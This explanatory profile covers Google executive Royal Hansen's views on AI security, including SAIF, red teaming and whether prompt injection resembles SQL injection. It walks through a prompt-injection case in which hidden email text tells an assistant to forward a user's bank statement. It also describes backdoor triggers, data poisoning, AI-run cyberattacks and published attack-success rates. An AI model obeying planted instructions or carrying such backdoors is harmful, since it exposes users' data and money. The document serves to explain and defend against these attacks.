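# Royal Hansen's interviews, talks and articles on AI security

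## Who is Royal Hansen, and where has he spoken about AI security?

Royal Hansen is a vice president of engineering at Google. For several years he led the company's privacy, safety and security engineering, the central group that defends its products and users against attack, and he has spoken for Google on AI security since 2023. In *The Prompt* (2023), he told Phil Venables, then chief information security officer of Google's cloud business, that Google looks at the subject through "two lenses", using AI to improve safety and security and protecting AI itself from attack. Hansen has since said repeatedly that companies should secure AI by extending the practices they already apply to ordinary software, and that AI can help those who defend computer systems more than those who attack them.

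### From software developer to Google

Hansen studied computer science at Yale. The Yale Daily News (2023) lists him in the class of 1997. He also held a Fulbright fellowship in information sciences and Arabic at the United Arab Emirates University, according to *Royal Hansen, VP of Engineering, Google* (2025), the biography that accompanied his testimony to Congress. His first job in the field was as a software developer at the consultancy Sapient, according to the notes for *SAIF*, a podcast episode from Snyk, which sells security tools to programmers.

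He moved into security at @stake, a small consultancy that Symantec later bought. In Brunswick Review's *On security, digital hygiene & the cobbler’s children*, he explained the business using *Sneakers*, the 1992 film in which Robert Redford's team breaks into a bank on the bank's behalf to test its controls. @stake tried to sell "the services of basement hackers" to banks building new websites and moving money through them.

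Hansen then spent most of his career at banks and other financial firms, "because bankers were the people who cared." He was a senior vice president at Fidelity Investments and held a leadership post at Morgan Stanley. At Goldman Sachs he was a managing director and led application security, data risk and business continuity planning worldwide, according to SIFMA's *Royal Hansen*, a profile from the trade association of US securities firms. His last post before Google was executive vice president of enterprise IT risk and information security at American Express, according to MIT Technology Review's *Royal Hansen*. People in such jobs decide how much risk a firm will take for a given gain, and they answer to regulators for the decision. Hansen still reasons this way about AI, telling Brunswick Review that society should not shut down innovations because it fears the tradeoffs and adding,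 "To me that's just risk management."

Brunswick Review (2025) published that interview in March. In it, Hansen said he had joined Google "going on seven years ago", so he must have arrived in about 2018. He said the job attracted him because security work at Google could reach every industry, not only banks. His early titles included vice president of security and CISO of Google Cloud. By 2022 he was vice president of engineering for privacy, safety and security.

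### His present role

Google has described his current job in two ways. Hansen (2025), in *Testimony of Royal Hansen*, told two House subcommittees on 17 December 2025 that he serves as vice president of privacy, safety and security engineering. The accompanying biography calls him vice president of engineering and says he "most recently" led that team. Two conference organisers used the same past-tense wording earlier that year, in GovWare's *Royal Hansen* and Warsaw Security Forum's *Royal Hansen*.

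Evan Kotsovinos was by then using the title. He signed Kotsovinos and Flynn's *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (2025), which Google published on 6 October, as vice president for privacy, safety and security. An undated profile, Sofia Forum's *Evan Kotsovinos*, describes his team in the same phrases Google had used for Hansen's. Google's own podcast also suggests that Hansen's role had changed. Its hosts billed him as "CISO, Alphabet" (Google's parent company) in the Cloud Security Podcast (2024) in September 2024, and as "former CISO of Alphabet" in January 2026 in Cloud Security Podcast's *EP258 Why Your Security Strategy Needs an Immune System, Not a Fortress* (2026).

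Some web pages still give Hansen's old title. The author card on his *Cloud CISO Perspectives* column of 27 February (Hansen, 2026) has it, although the byline a few lines below reads only "vice-president, Engineering". His author page on Google's company blog, *Royal Hansen*, also gives it in the present tense. Probably Kotsovinos took over the team by early October 2025, Hansen kept his rank and moved to less defined work on "safety innovations across Google", and nobody updated the pages. But Hansen also gave the old title in his testimony to Congress, ten weeks after Kotsovinos had signed with it, which doesn't fit this explanation well. The date of the change is therefore uncertain, but Hansen is certainly a Google vice president.

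### The terms he uses

The service that @stake sold to banks is now called red teaming. A red team is a group of friendly hackers who attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses. Google has one for AI, and Hansen told Venables that its members rehearse attacks such as data poisoning, which means slipping false examples into the data a model learns from.

A zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, is the most valuable thing a hacker can find. The name refers to how many days they have had to fix it. Google's Project Zero team looks for such flaws in the company's own products and in other widely used software. In CTech's *Google VP*, Hansen described the team as 20 of the best hackers in the world, who expose the flaws they find so that attackers can no longer exploit them.

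He discusses two kinds of attack together in his arguments. The older is SQL injection, named after SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a shop's website asks for an order number and pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command that fetches every order with that number. A customer types `4821`. An attacker types `4821 OR 1=1`, and the database runs the extra text as part of the command, though the programmer expected only a value. Since 1 always equals 1, every row matches, and the database returns every customer's order.

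Prompt injection does something similar to an AI model. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email. An attacker has hidden an instruction in one of the messages, in white text on a white background, to forward the user's latest bank statement to an outside address. The model receives the request and the emails together as text, so it may follow the hidden instruction. Google compared the two attacks in June 2023 in *Introducing Google's Secure AI Framework*, the post that launched SAIF, its six-element scheme for securing AI systems. Hansen was still making the same comparison in his February 2026 column.

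How much harm the hidden line causes depends on what the assistant can do. A chatbot that follows it writes a bad summary, but an AI agent, a system that takes actions with tools to pursue a goal, can send the bank statement.

Attackers can also attack a system before it reaches its users, through its software supply chain, which consists of the outside code, data, models and tools engineers use to build it and the steps by which those parts reach them. A programmer who adds a free date-formatting package to a banking app is trusting everyone who can alter that package. A company that downloads a ready-made AI model likewise trusts whoever trained it and whoever chose the training data. In *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, Richardson and Hansen (2023) named model tampering and data poisoning as supply chain threats.

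### Where he has spoken

In April 2023, before Google had a framework for AI, Hansen talked with the journalist Katie Couric about cyber risk for business leaders in a video produced by Google, Think with Google's *Cybersecurity in 2023* (2023). AI became his main public subject that summer. In July he spoke at the Aspen Security Forum, a US conference on national security and foreign policy. Google's *On the Ground* (2023) reports his remark there that the company's security analysts were already using AI to streamline the manual parts of their jobs. The conversation with Snyk followed on 2 October and ran for 54 minutes, according to the directory entry Metacast's *SAIF* (2023). In February 2024, just before a weekend of talks at the Munich Security Conference, he signed a policy statement with a Google colleague, Venables and Hansen's *How AI can strengthen digital security* (2024). CTech,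 the English-language site of the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, published its interview with Hansen on 13 January 2026, and the index page CTech's *Royal Hansen* credits it to the reporter Omer Kabir.

| Date | Venue | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Google blog | Company announcement | SAIF |
| 18–21 July 2023 | Aspen Security Forum | Conference remarks, in Google's account | AI in the work of security analysts |
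| 20 July 2023 | Venables's Google Cloud newsletter | Written questions and answers | Google's AI red team, SAIF, online misinformation |
| 2 October 2023 | The Secure Developer, a Snyk podcast | Recorded interview | Risk management and standards for AI security |
| 26 October 2023 | Google blog | Post by Richardson and Hansen | Rewards for outsiders who report flaws in AI; the AI supply chain |
| 2 November 2023 | Tsai Center, Yale | Talk and discussion, in the Yale Daily News account | AI safety and digital infrastructure |
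| 16 February 2024 | Google blog | Post by Venables and Hansen | AI as a help to defenders |
| 9 September 2024 | Cloud Security Podcast | Recorded interview | Security at Google's scale; advice on generative AI |
| March 2025 | Brunswick Review | Magazine interview, held by video | His career, AI risks, AI in defence |
| 22 October 2025 | GovWare, Singapore | Conference session, known from the programme | "Cybersecurity Reimagined with AI" |
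| 17 December 2025 | House Committee on Homeland Security | Written testimony by Hansen | Google's position on AI and cybersecurity |
| 12 January 2026 | Cloud Security Podcast | Recorded interview | Security as an immune system |
| 13 January 2026 | CTech | Newspaper interview, during a visit to Israel | AI agents, zero-days, automatic repair of code |
| 27 February 2026 | Google Cloud blog | Column by Hansen | AI threats, governance, agents for security teams |

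The Warsaw conference's website and *Royal Hansen*, a page from the RSA Conference, a large annual gathering of the security industry, both profile Hansen but name no session, so they don't prove that he spoke at either event. GovWare lists a date and room for him, which establishes the topic but not what he said. Fox News' *Google executive details strategy to help power scientific research* is an undated television interview about the push to slow AI development and whether the United States has the energy to win the AI race.

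His opinion writing appears on Google's sites. It is good evidence of Google's commitments but rather poor evidence of Hansen's independent views. He co-signed the 2023 and 2024 blog posts with another vice president, and both mostly announce grants, new tools and a larger bounty programme. The February 2026 column is signed by him alone, but it also advertises a series of free Google Cloud talks, and several of the defences it describes are Google products.

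Hansen's exchange with Venables is best read as a Google statement in the form of an interview, because someone prepared Hansen's answers from company text. It looks more personal because the two men were colleagues and Venables had earlier been CISO at Goldman Sachs, another of Hansen's former employers, as tl;dr sec's *Google Cloud CISO* records. Asked how AI had evolved at Google, Hansen answered that SAIF combines the habits Google had formed in securing ordinary software with its "understanding of security megatrends and risks specific to AI systems". Google had published those words, apart from a hyphen, in its SAIF announcement the month before, and Hansen's list of the threats that SAIF addresses follows the announcement almost as closely.

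A witness who testifies to Congress for a company presents the company's position, even though the testimony carries the witness's name. Hansen gave his name and title in the first person, then switched to "our team" and "we".

Hansen sounds most like himself in the long interviews, which contain ideas and images that his signed posts lack. He worries that security staff will be the cobbler's children, too busy fretting about AI to use it themselves. The Cloud Security Podcast's notes for January 2026 credit him with an argument against the "God-like designer", the engineer who tries to calculate every risk in advance as if building a bridge. That argument is slightly at odds with a framework of six elements, which is a reason to think it is his own. None of the hosts was disinterested, however. The Cloud Security Podcast belongs to Google, and Snyk has a commercial interest in persuading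 companies to spend on software security. Chelsea Magnant, who interviewed him for Brunswick Review, used to work with his team at Google and often staffed his meetings with policymakers in Washington, as the magazine disclosed at the outset. Her questions are friendly, and when he told her that state-backed and criminal groups were not yet using generative AI for any novel form of attack, she did not ask how Google could know.

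Two accounts are by journalists with no tie to Google. In the Yale Daily News story, which is short, Hansen cautions against hasty development of AI, a caution that is weaker in the company posts. Kabir's interview is longer, and Kabir asks harder questions. The wording of its quotations needs some care, because they may have been translated into Hebrew and back before CTech published them. In them, Hansen talks about "Project Mender", a tool that Google had announced three months earlier as CodeMender. Kabir pressed him on how Google tells a criminal from a legitimate security researcher. Hansen said that Google blocks some malicious uses of Gemini, its AI model, but that he does not rely on blocking forever, because people can download other companies' models that have no such restrictions and run them on their own machines. Neither of the signed posts of 2023 and 2024 contains this concession.

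## How does he apply established security practice to AI?

In October 2023 Guy Podjarny, the host of the Snyk podcast, asked Hansen what alarmed him most about AI and security. Hansen feared that companies rushing to adopt AI would forget how to secure ordinary software: "if we lose those 25 years of software security expertise, we're going backwards". The resulting flaws would be in the hastily assembled servers, databases and code underneath the chatbot, not in the chatbot itself.

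He used the same figure in his Brunswick Review interview in March 2025, though by then this worry came second to his fear that security staff would not use AI themselves. He added that a few AI providers were already neglecting the basics, but did not name them.

Hansen's Google colleague Venables gave the same warning when SAIF launched, in Axios' *Google lays out its vision for securing AI* (2023). A month later, two more colleagues, Fabian and Crisp (2023), predicted in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role* that most attacks on real AI systems would be "run-of-the-mill". Ordinary weaknesses still matter. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports in *AI risk and resilience* (2026) that attackers most often broke in by exploiting software vulnerabilities, for the sixth year running. That finding covers intrusions of every kind, not only those into AI systems.

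### The six elements of SAIF

Hansen told Podjarny that SAIF distills what Google had learned since 2011, when a team inside its security group began using machine learning. The conceptual framework names six areas of work and leaves most technical choices to the company adopting it. A companion guide, Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach*, suggests controls for each area.

1. *Expand strong security foundations to the AI ecosystem.* Hansen starts with an inventory. A company should know exactly which packages and programs its AI runs on, including tools that data scientists adopted outside the IT department. He also described how Google handles a basic control, the checking of user input. Its programmers use approved code for the job, and a scan confirms that they did. This takes much less effort than hunting for every mistake that tens of thousands of developers might make.
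2. *Extend detection and response.* The people who watch for attacks need to learn what an attack on AI looks like. They can monitor what goes into a model and what comes out, and they can write an incident plan that covers, say, a chatbot disclosing private data.
3. *Automate defences.* Hansen wants analysts in the security operations centre to use AI, partly because using it is the best way to understand it. In Google's example, an AI system reads a malicious program and the analyst then asks it to write a rule for detecting similar ones. People still make the important decisions.
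4. *Harmonise platform controls.* Every AI tool in a company should get the same protections, so that no team has to invent its own. Google builds them into Vertex AI, the platform on which its customers develop and run models.
5. *Adapt controls and speed up feedback.* Models change too fast for a company to start a two-week project each time it learns something. When a red team finds a way to misuse a system, its findings should go back into the defences. Hansen would like the verdicts of staff who review harmful content to adjust the model directly.
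6. *Contextualise risks in the surrounding business.* A bank secures its AI to protect deposits, so its fraud team belongs in the work alongside its engineers. Google advises companies to list their models and to guard those used in healthcare or finance more heavily than those used in marketing.

Podjarny read the list as an order of maturity. He suggested that a company that does only one thing should do the first, and that it cannot do the fourth without the first. "Correct," Hansen replied, adding that each element ought to lead to the next. This seems to contradict the guide, where Google wrote that the elements are "not intended to be applied in chronological order". Both can be true if the list is ordered by priority. A company without an inventory cannot apply consistent controls to its AI, because it does not know what it has, but it can run a red team exercise before the inventory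 is finished. Podjarny also said that a company that does not know how to monitor its AI in use should think twice about which systems it releases, and Hansen called this fair.

### Models and prompts as software

Hansen treats a deployed model like a configuration file, a separate file of settings that a program reads when it runs. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and it does nothing until a serving program loads it and passes it input. A company can therefore protect it with familiar integrity controls. Engineers record a cryptographic fingerprint of the file they approved, and the deployment system rejects any file whose fingerprint differs. Access rules keep people from altering or copying the weights while the model is running.

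The comparison makes models sound a little safer than they are. Fabian and Crisp explained that many model file formats can carry executable instructions, so opening a downloaded model can install malware. They concluded that a model's structure is effectively "code" and needs the same supply chain controls. A fingerprint also proves only that nobody has changed the file since it was approved. If an attacker poisoned the training data before then, the fingerprint will match and the model will still misbehave.

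For that reason, Hansen wants companies to track where models and data came from, using two tools from the software supply chain. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework that Google helped to launch, grades the evidence that software was built as its producer claims and that nobody tampered with it on the way. Hansen argued that AI should not have a separate scheme, saying, "It's all software. It's all data." He later also mentioned model and data cards, which record what data went into a model, its risks and its scores on safety and security tests.

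Hansen compares a prompt to JavaScript, the code that web pages run in a browser, because a chatbot passes the visitor's words to the model, where they can change what it does, while a conventional web application handles them with code. Engineers who treat a prompt as code assume that outside text may contain commands, so they check it and restrict what it can trigger.

Hansen accepted that reviewing every version of an experimental model like a change to a program would not work, because researchers adjust their models far more often than programmers release software. Google instead sandboxes the work, confining it to a closed environment where a mistake cannot spread. Podjarny pointed out that data scientists often develop directly in live systems and keep poor track of versions of their data, and that many security teams have no relationship with them. Hansen agreed that relationships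 matter as much as technical details. In the long term, he wants ready-made security components for AI so that researchers don't have to think about security.

### One malicious email, layer by layer

In the earlier example, a user asks an assistant to summarize the day's email, and a hidden line in one message tells it to forward a bank statement. Hansen advised Podjarny to "work at all layers". Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes Gemini's layers of defense in enough detail to trace that message through them.

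As a first check, a classifier (a separate model trained to recognise malicious instructions) scans the emails before Gemini answers and removes the dangerous one. The classifier may miss it if the attacker's wording is unfamiliar.

Gemini then reads the message. Google has trained it on many such attacks, teaching it to follow the user's original request. The system also surrounds the email text with reminders to stick to the user's task.

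If the model obeys the attacker anyway, output checks can remove suspicious links and block images from outside addresses, since either could carry private data to the attacker. These checks would do little to stop the model from forwarding an attachment, which requires limits on its actions. Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky operations, such as deleting calendar events. A similar prompt would show the user a request to send a bank statement to a stranger. An assistant with permission only to read email could not send the statement at all. Hansen put most emphasis on the actions a system can take, asking of any system, "what action is it going to take? That's where the risk occurs".

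### What Google's red team found

Fabian and Crisp described six kinds of attack that Google's AI red team rehearses. In a prompt attack, hidden text in a phishing email might persuade an AI filter to label the email legitimate. Training data extraction recovers names, passwords or other details that a model memorised. Backdooring a model means changing it so that a particular trigger produces a chosen result. For example, a student might get into an essay-marking model and retrain it to give top marks to any essay containing the word "Serendipity". The student could achieve the same result through data poisoning, by inserting the word into all the best essays before the model is trained on them. Adversarial examples are inputs altered to fool a model, such as a photo of a dog that it classifies as a cat. Exfiltration means stealing the model, either by copying the file or by asking it enough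 questions to train an imitation.

Hansen set out the AI red team's lessons in *Findings from our AI Red Team's first report (Q&A)* (Venables, 2023), in words close to the report's own. He said that locking down systems and models helps a great deal against poisoning and backdoors, and that defenders can detect many attacks on AI by the usual methods. Prompt attacks may need several layers of protection, and some findings have no simple fix. Describing the team's work to Podjarny, he said Google had put three AI researchers with no security background alongside three of its hackers, because neither group knew enough to test a model alone.

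People could not test every version of Gemini by hand, so Google automated much of the testing. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes a system that keeps generating hidden instructions and trying them on Gemini. The company then trains Gemini to ignore those that worked. The tests also showed that a fixed set of attacks can overstate how well a defence works. Several techniques did well against such a set but much worse once the attacks adapted to them. Hansen reused much of this account in his testimony to Congress in December 2025, but left out its statement that no model is completely immune.

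Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that training on a larger collection of attacks left agents easier to hijack when the attacks repeated one another. Google checks newly discovered attacks for duplicates before generating variants for training, according to Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. This is a partial safeguard, because the variants will help only if they differ in more than wording.

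### Agents, data and provenance

SAIF was always meant for use beyond Google. Hansen told Brunswick Review that SAIF became the basis for the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), the industry group that Google co-founded to develop shared security methods. CoSAI works on the AI software supply chain, preparing defenders, governing AI security risks and secure designs for agents. In September 2025, CoSAI announced that Google had donated SAIF data to it.

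Kotsovinos and Flynn, not Hansen, announced SAIF 2.0 in October. It adds a map of the risks that agents face and three principles: an agent must have clearly defined human controllers, its powers must be carefully limited, and people must be able to observe its actions and planning. *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) had described the underlying approach in May, calling it "hybrid defense-in-depth". Hansen mentioned SAIF 2.0 in only one sentence of his testimony.

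Two months later, in *How Google approaches critical security topics, from fundamentals to AI*, Hansen (2026) added a recommendation of his own for tamper-proof records of origin for models, for the servers that coordinate agents and for the tools that agents call. He also called data "the new perimeter". Companies used to defend a perimeter between their own network and the internet, but an attacker can poison a model from outside that perimeter by altering a web page that the model later learns from. Fabian and Crisp had cited research suggesting that control of 0.01% of a dataset might be enough to poison a model.

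The emphasis on provenance has held up well. Mandiant reports that in February 2026 researchers found malware disguised as add-on skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent. In another case, an attacker hijacked a programmer's AI coding assistant, which then recommended a poisoned package. The attacker got into the company through the programmer's session, and a worm spread through about 100 of its code repositories. Mandiant's remedy was to check each package an assistant recommends against a cryptographic checksum and an approved list. Hansen would have recognised this as ordinary supply chain security, although it required a new check when the assistant suggests a package.

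### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

Hansen's method works less well for prompt injection. Podjarny objected in 2023 that programmers can reduce SQL injection to a finite set of correct answers. Prompt injection seemed to him closer to phishing, because the attacker persuades the model to do something, and nobody expects that kind of persuasion to disappear. Hansen admitted to "thinking roughly in the same way". He hoped that better training would make models harder to fool but said that engineers should never rely on training alone, so he also wanted checks before and after the model.

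That was a substantial concession, yet he still used the comparison in his 2026 column. His 2025 testimony contains, almost word for word, the sentence from Google's 2023 launch post about adapting SQL injection defences such as "input sanitization and limiting".

Nine days before the testimony, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published an article attacking the analogy, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argued that security professionals who believe the analogy will choose the wrong defences. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by sending the database the program's command and the customer's input separately. In the shop example, the database would treat `4821 OR 1=1` as a strange order number and find no match, without ever running the extra text. A language model has no such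 separation and only predicts what text comes next, so no equivalent fix exists and there may never be one.

David C prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Engineers can fix an ordinary program with this flaw, but he thinks they should assume that a language model can always be confused, and limit what it can do. One rule he found attractive is that a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be unable to forward bank statements, however persuasive the message. He suggests that a company that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not want to use a language model for the job.

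In practice David C and Hansen are fairly close, since both would restrict what the assistant can do. David C pointed readers to work by Google researchers on designing systems this way. But the SQL comparison is a poor summary of what Hansen recommends. It puts input cleaning first, whereas David C warned that attackers can endlessly rephrase an instruction to get past a filter for known bad text. A member of Congress could also reasonably infer from the comparison that prompt injection has a known fix. Gavish, on Google's own AI security team, was more candid four months later, writing that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

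Tests published in 2026 support layering defences, especially those that do not depend on a model's judgement. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers attacked models that held secrets, and a separate output filter stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks. The filter had an easier task than most because its designers knew exactly which secrets to look for. A combination of defences that relied on the model did not prevent leaks but made them much less severe. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Nandy (2026) added four safeguards to a system of six cooperating agents, and the share of successful attacks fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. Giving each agent only the tools its role required eliminated attacks in which an agent gains powers it should not have.

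Models left to resist on their own did less well. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public contest in which attacks succeeded against all 13 leading models tested, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. The highest rate was against Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the model family that Google had called its most secure. The contest gave attackers more information than they would usually have, and it did not test the other protections in Google's products. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models, found that greater capability did not by itself make models more robust, so companies cannot simply wait for smarter ones. It also found that filters designed for chatbots worked poorly against instructions hidden in an agent's surroundings.

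Targeted work on the models has nevertheless quickly made them more resistant to attack. In February 2026 VentureBeat reported that safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the breach rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1% in one setting where the model operated a computer screen. No attack succeeded against its successor, Opus 5, in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In a broader test, attackers given 15 attempts still succeeded 2% of the time. An attacker can send the same email to millions of people, so even at that rate an assistant that reads it should not be able to forward a bank statement unless the user asks it to.

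## Why does he expect AI to help defenders more than attackers?

The defender's dilemma is that defenders have to stop every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Hansen told Congress that "there has never been a reliable way to tip that balance", but he believes AI can do it. In 2023 his reason was the number of people who work in defence, and by the end of 2025 it was how quickly they could repair software.

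### One attacker and 3,000 defenders

On the Snyk podcast, Podjarny asked whether attackers might gain more from AI than defenders, since they could use it to personalise phishing and generate millions of exploits. Hansen replied by comparing one attacker with the 3,000 people doing security at a big company. He argued that AI makes the attacker a little better and each of the 3,000 better by the same amount, so defenders gain far more in total, by his estimate more than ten times as much. He admitted that his job might make him think this way.

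Podjarny replied that AI might expand the attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could try to get into, as much as it increases productivity. Defenders would then be better at their work but have far more of it. Hansen agreed that everyone would be affected and called this a big reason for SAIF, but he did not reassess whether AI would still help defenders more than attackers.

A hypothetical example shows how much the objection matters. Suppose a company has 1,000 systems, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a breach this year. The chance that all 1,000 avoid a breach is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one breach is about 63%. If AI tools halve each system's risk, the company's overall risk falls to about 39%. But if the company also uses AI to build another 1,000 systems, the overall risk returns to about 63%, even though each system is half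 as likely to be breached.

Doubling the number of attacks on the original systems would have much the same effect. Hansen's calculation assumes a single attacker, which was reasonable when every attack needed skilled people. Google's *The evolving role of the red team* acknowledges that human constraints used to limit the scale of attacks. But one criminal running a thousand agents is no longer outnumbered in the same way.

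In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University, examined 18 arguments about which side has the advantage. One is that defenders outnumber attackers, but Lohn gave a better reason to favor defenders, which is that they share what they learn. When one company discovers a new attack technique, others can receive a rule for detecting it automatically, whereas attackers who share a technique also warn their targets. AI defenders could share discoveries in the same way. But AI could also let less skilled people attack, give each attacker more agents, and enlarge the attack surface. Lohn concluded that the subject is too complicated for a single answer.

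In one of Hansen's examples, a defender with the better AI can still lose. The defender's AI finds and closes a million weaknesses, while the attacker's finds only a thousand, but the attacker can get in if any one of the thousand is missing from the million. This assumes that the two systems search more or less at random. If the better AI finds everything the weaker one would, the attacker needs an equally good AI to succeed. Hansen's later argument is much stronger in this second case.

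### Finding flaws and repairing them

Hansen told CTech in January 2026 that "the only way to win" is for defenders everywhere to find and fix vulnerabilities as quickly as attackers can exploit them. This argument is stronger than the one about 3,000 defenders because it doesn't depend on how many people each side has and anyone can check it by measuring how long each side takes. It is conditional on defenders being fast enough, so Hansen has to show that AI will make them so.

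Hansen begins his account with Project Zero, Google's team of elite hackers. He told CTech that Google founded it 15 years ago, after Chinese hackers broke into the company. Google launched Project Zero in 2014, less than 12 years before the interview. The 15-year figure fits the break-in, which he had dated in his testimony to over 15 years ago. In that testimony, he linked the break-in to a different Google project, a "zero trust" network that continuously checks every user and device, wherever they connect from. He probably confused the two projects, though the error may have come from the translation.

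Project Zero and Google DeepMind developed Big Sleep, an AI system that looks for zero-day vulnerabilities. Hansen explained to CTech how Google's models do this, though he did not mention Big Sleep by name. The model builds a representation of the program and tracks how data flows through it. It then examines each interface for anomalies, feeds in unexpected input and records how the program behaves. For example, if a program sets aside space for a 50-character name, the model might find that nothing checks the length, send 5,000 characters and see whether the program crashes or overwrites other data. Google trained it on the classic types of flaw, but Hansen said Gemini already did much of this naturally, because people use it to write and test code.

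CodeMender starts once someone has located the flaw. It analyses the root cause, writes a patch and tests it before it goes into the product. The tests matter because a bad patch can do as much damage as an attack. Lohn's example is the 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed computers and grounded airlines. Hansen told Congress that this ability to repair code "will be the most significant security advancement in many years".

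The strongest example Hansen gave Congress was a flaw that attackers knew about and planned to use. Big Sleep found it, and Google reported it for patching before the attackers could use it. But a single example is limited evidence, and Hansen gave no totals for either tool. He said only that Big Sleep had found "multiple flaws" in widely used software.

In January 2026 he said that the tools were available only within Google and would eventually reach others in products or as open source. Google was still using both in May, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), part of a series on how attackers use AI. In September, Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan (2026) reported a larger result in *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure*. Google's agents scan every code change the company deploys on its infrastructure, across hundreds of millions of lines,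 and stop hundreds of vulnerabilities a month. That is impressive, although the count doesn't include the vulnerabilities they missed. The evidence also covers only Google, which writes its own software and can change it whenever it likes.

### Why he does not rely on blocking

Hansen told CTech that blocking misuse of Gemini would not be enough forever, because attackers can run unrestricted models of their own.

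In 2026, attackers ran their own AI models, which Google cannot cut off by closing accounts. A group linked to China broke into American medical facilities and hosted its own model on cloud systems it had compromised, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) describes hackers who combined leading models with others that they ran locally.

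Google has trouble telling attackers from legitimate users, even on its own service. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers who told Gemini to act as a security expert and help audit a router for flaws. A legitimate researcher could type the same request. Other attackers automatically created new accounts, so losing one mattered little. Google still disables the accounts it catches, which makes attacks harder, but a patch works whichever model the attacker used.

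### The cobbler's children

None of this helps defenders who don't use AI. Hansen made this point to Brunswick Review by comparing them to the cobbler's children, who have no shoes although their father makes them for everyone else. He worried that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, could distract them.

He described Google's own use of AI in four tiers:

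- *Foundations.* Teams secure the AI systems themselves, using SAIF and the work of CoSAI.
- *Everyday work.* Security staff use AI to summarise emails and incidents and to write tickets. Hansen called this relatively basic but said it saves a lot of time.
- *Specific applications.* Security engineers work with the developers of Gemini's coding agent so that the code it writes is secure from the start.
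- *The frontier.* AI extends the abilities of expert hackers, who look for zero-days and fix them before anyone else finds them.

Only a few companies could attempt the last of these, but almost any security team could start on the everyday work at once.

Hansen's confidence comes largely from Google's older products. The company has used AI for more than a decade to stop spam and phishing in Gmail, and has also used it to detect malware in its app store and protect browsers from malicious sites. He told CTech that the new models identify scams well even without large sets of training examples. Staff can write a policy in plain language, such as blocking scams that try to withdraw cryptocurrency, and the model catches versions that nobody anticipated. This is evidence that AI can favour defence at very large scale. But email filtering is a favourable case, because Google runs the whole service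 and can improve the filter for every user at once, while a company that sells software has to wait for its customers to install a fix.

Hansen's plans for the security operations centre have become more ambitious. In 2023 he agreed with Podjarny that AI assistants excited him more than autonomous systems. Analysts often had to look through many screens to investigate an attack, and he wanted them to ask questions in one place instead. By March 2025 he could imagine agents doing most of the defending, "informed by experts". In his February 2026 column, he described a semi-autonomous centre, with the eventual goal of one that defends itself. In the semi-autonomous centre, agents sort alerts and hunt for intruders while analysts and forensics experts stay involved. They can question the system in ordinary language and save useful prompts for colleagues.

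### How his account of the threat changed

Over the same period, Hansen's description of the attackers became more alarming. In March 2025 he said they were not using generative AI for any new form of attack. In December he told Congress about "an important shift". He said attackers were "experimenting" with malware that queries a language model while running, to write new malicious functions or disguise its own code, though he called this "still nascent". His account closely follows Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published six weeks earlier, but is a little milder. The *Tracker* describes attackers as "deploying" this malware.

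He sounded more worried in February 2026, when his column listed AI-powered malware and automated intrusion among the most concerning developments because such attacks are much faster than those involving people and harder to stop. Two weeks earlier, Google's analysts had reported in the February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that attackers became more productive at reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development in the last quarter of 2025.

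Google's warnings soon went beyond his. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, although the attacker needed a valid login first. The tool's developer had written a mistaken assumption about trust into the code. Conventional scanners tend to miss such flaws because they look for crashes and unsafe handling of data. A language model can compare what the code does with what its author seems to have intended. Google warned the vendor and may have prevented a mass attack. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said in Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) that there were "probably many more" such cases.

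In September Google described criminals who used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to steal thousands of login credentials in less than six hours. The agents managed the scanning, fixed errors and changed internet addresses without help. The techniques were old, according to CyberInsider, and Google had not yet seen attackers fully automate both discovering a zero-day and exploiting it against a real target.

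Ten weeks later, Google reported what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. According to Otto, the hackers' system, which Google calls "exploit_agent", watches widely used software for patches and compares the code before and after each one. It infers the flaw from the difference, then writes an exploit and launches it. The stolen data appeared to come from French websites in media, entertainment and education. The tools were noisy and left plenty of traces for investigators.

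This method targets flaws that the vendor has already patched, so the AI isn't discovering unknown ones unaided. It still complicates Hansen's argument, because attackers can learn from every patch where the flaw was, and they can now automate that work. If CodeMender produces more patches faster, it protects people who install them promptly but may put everyone else in more danger.

### Who installs the patch?

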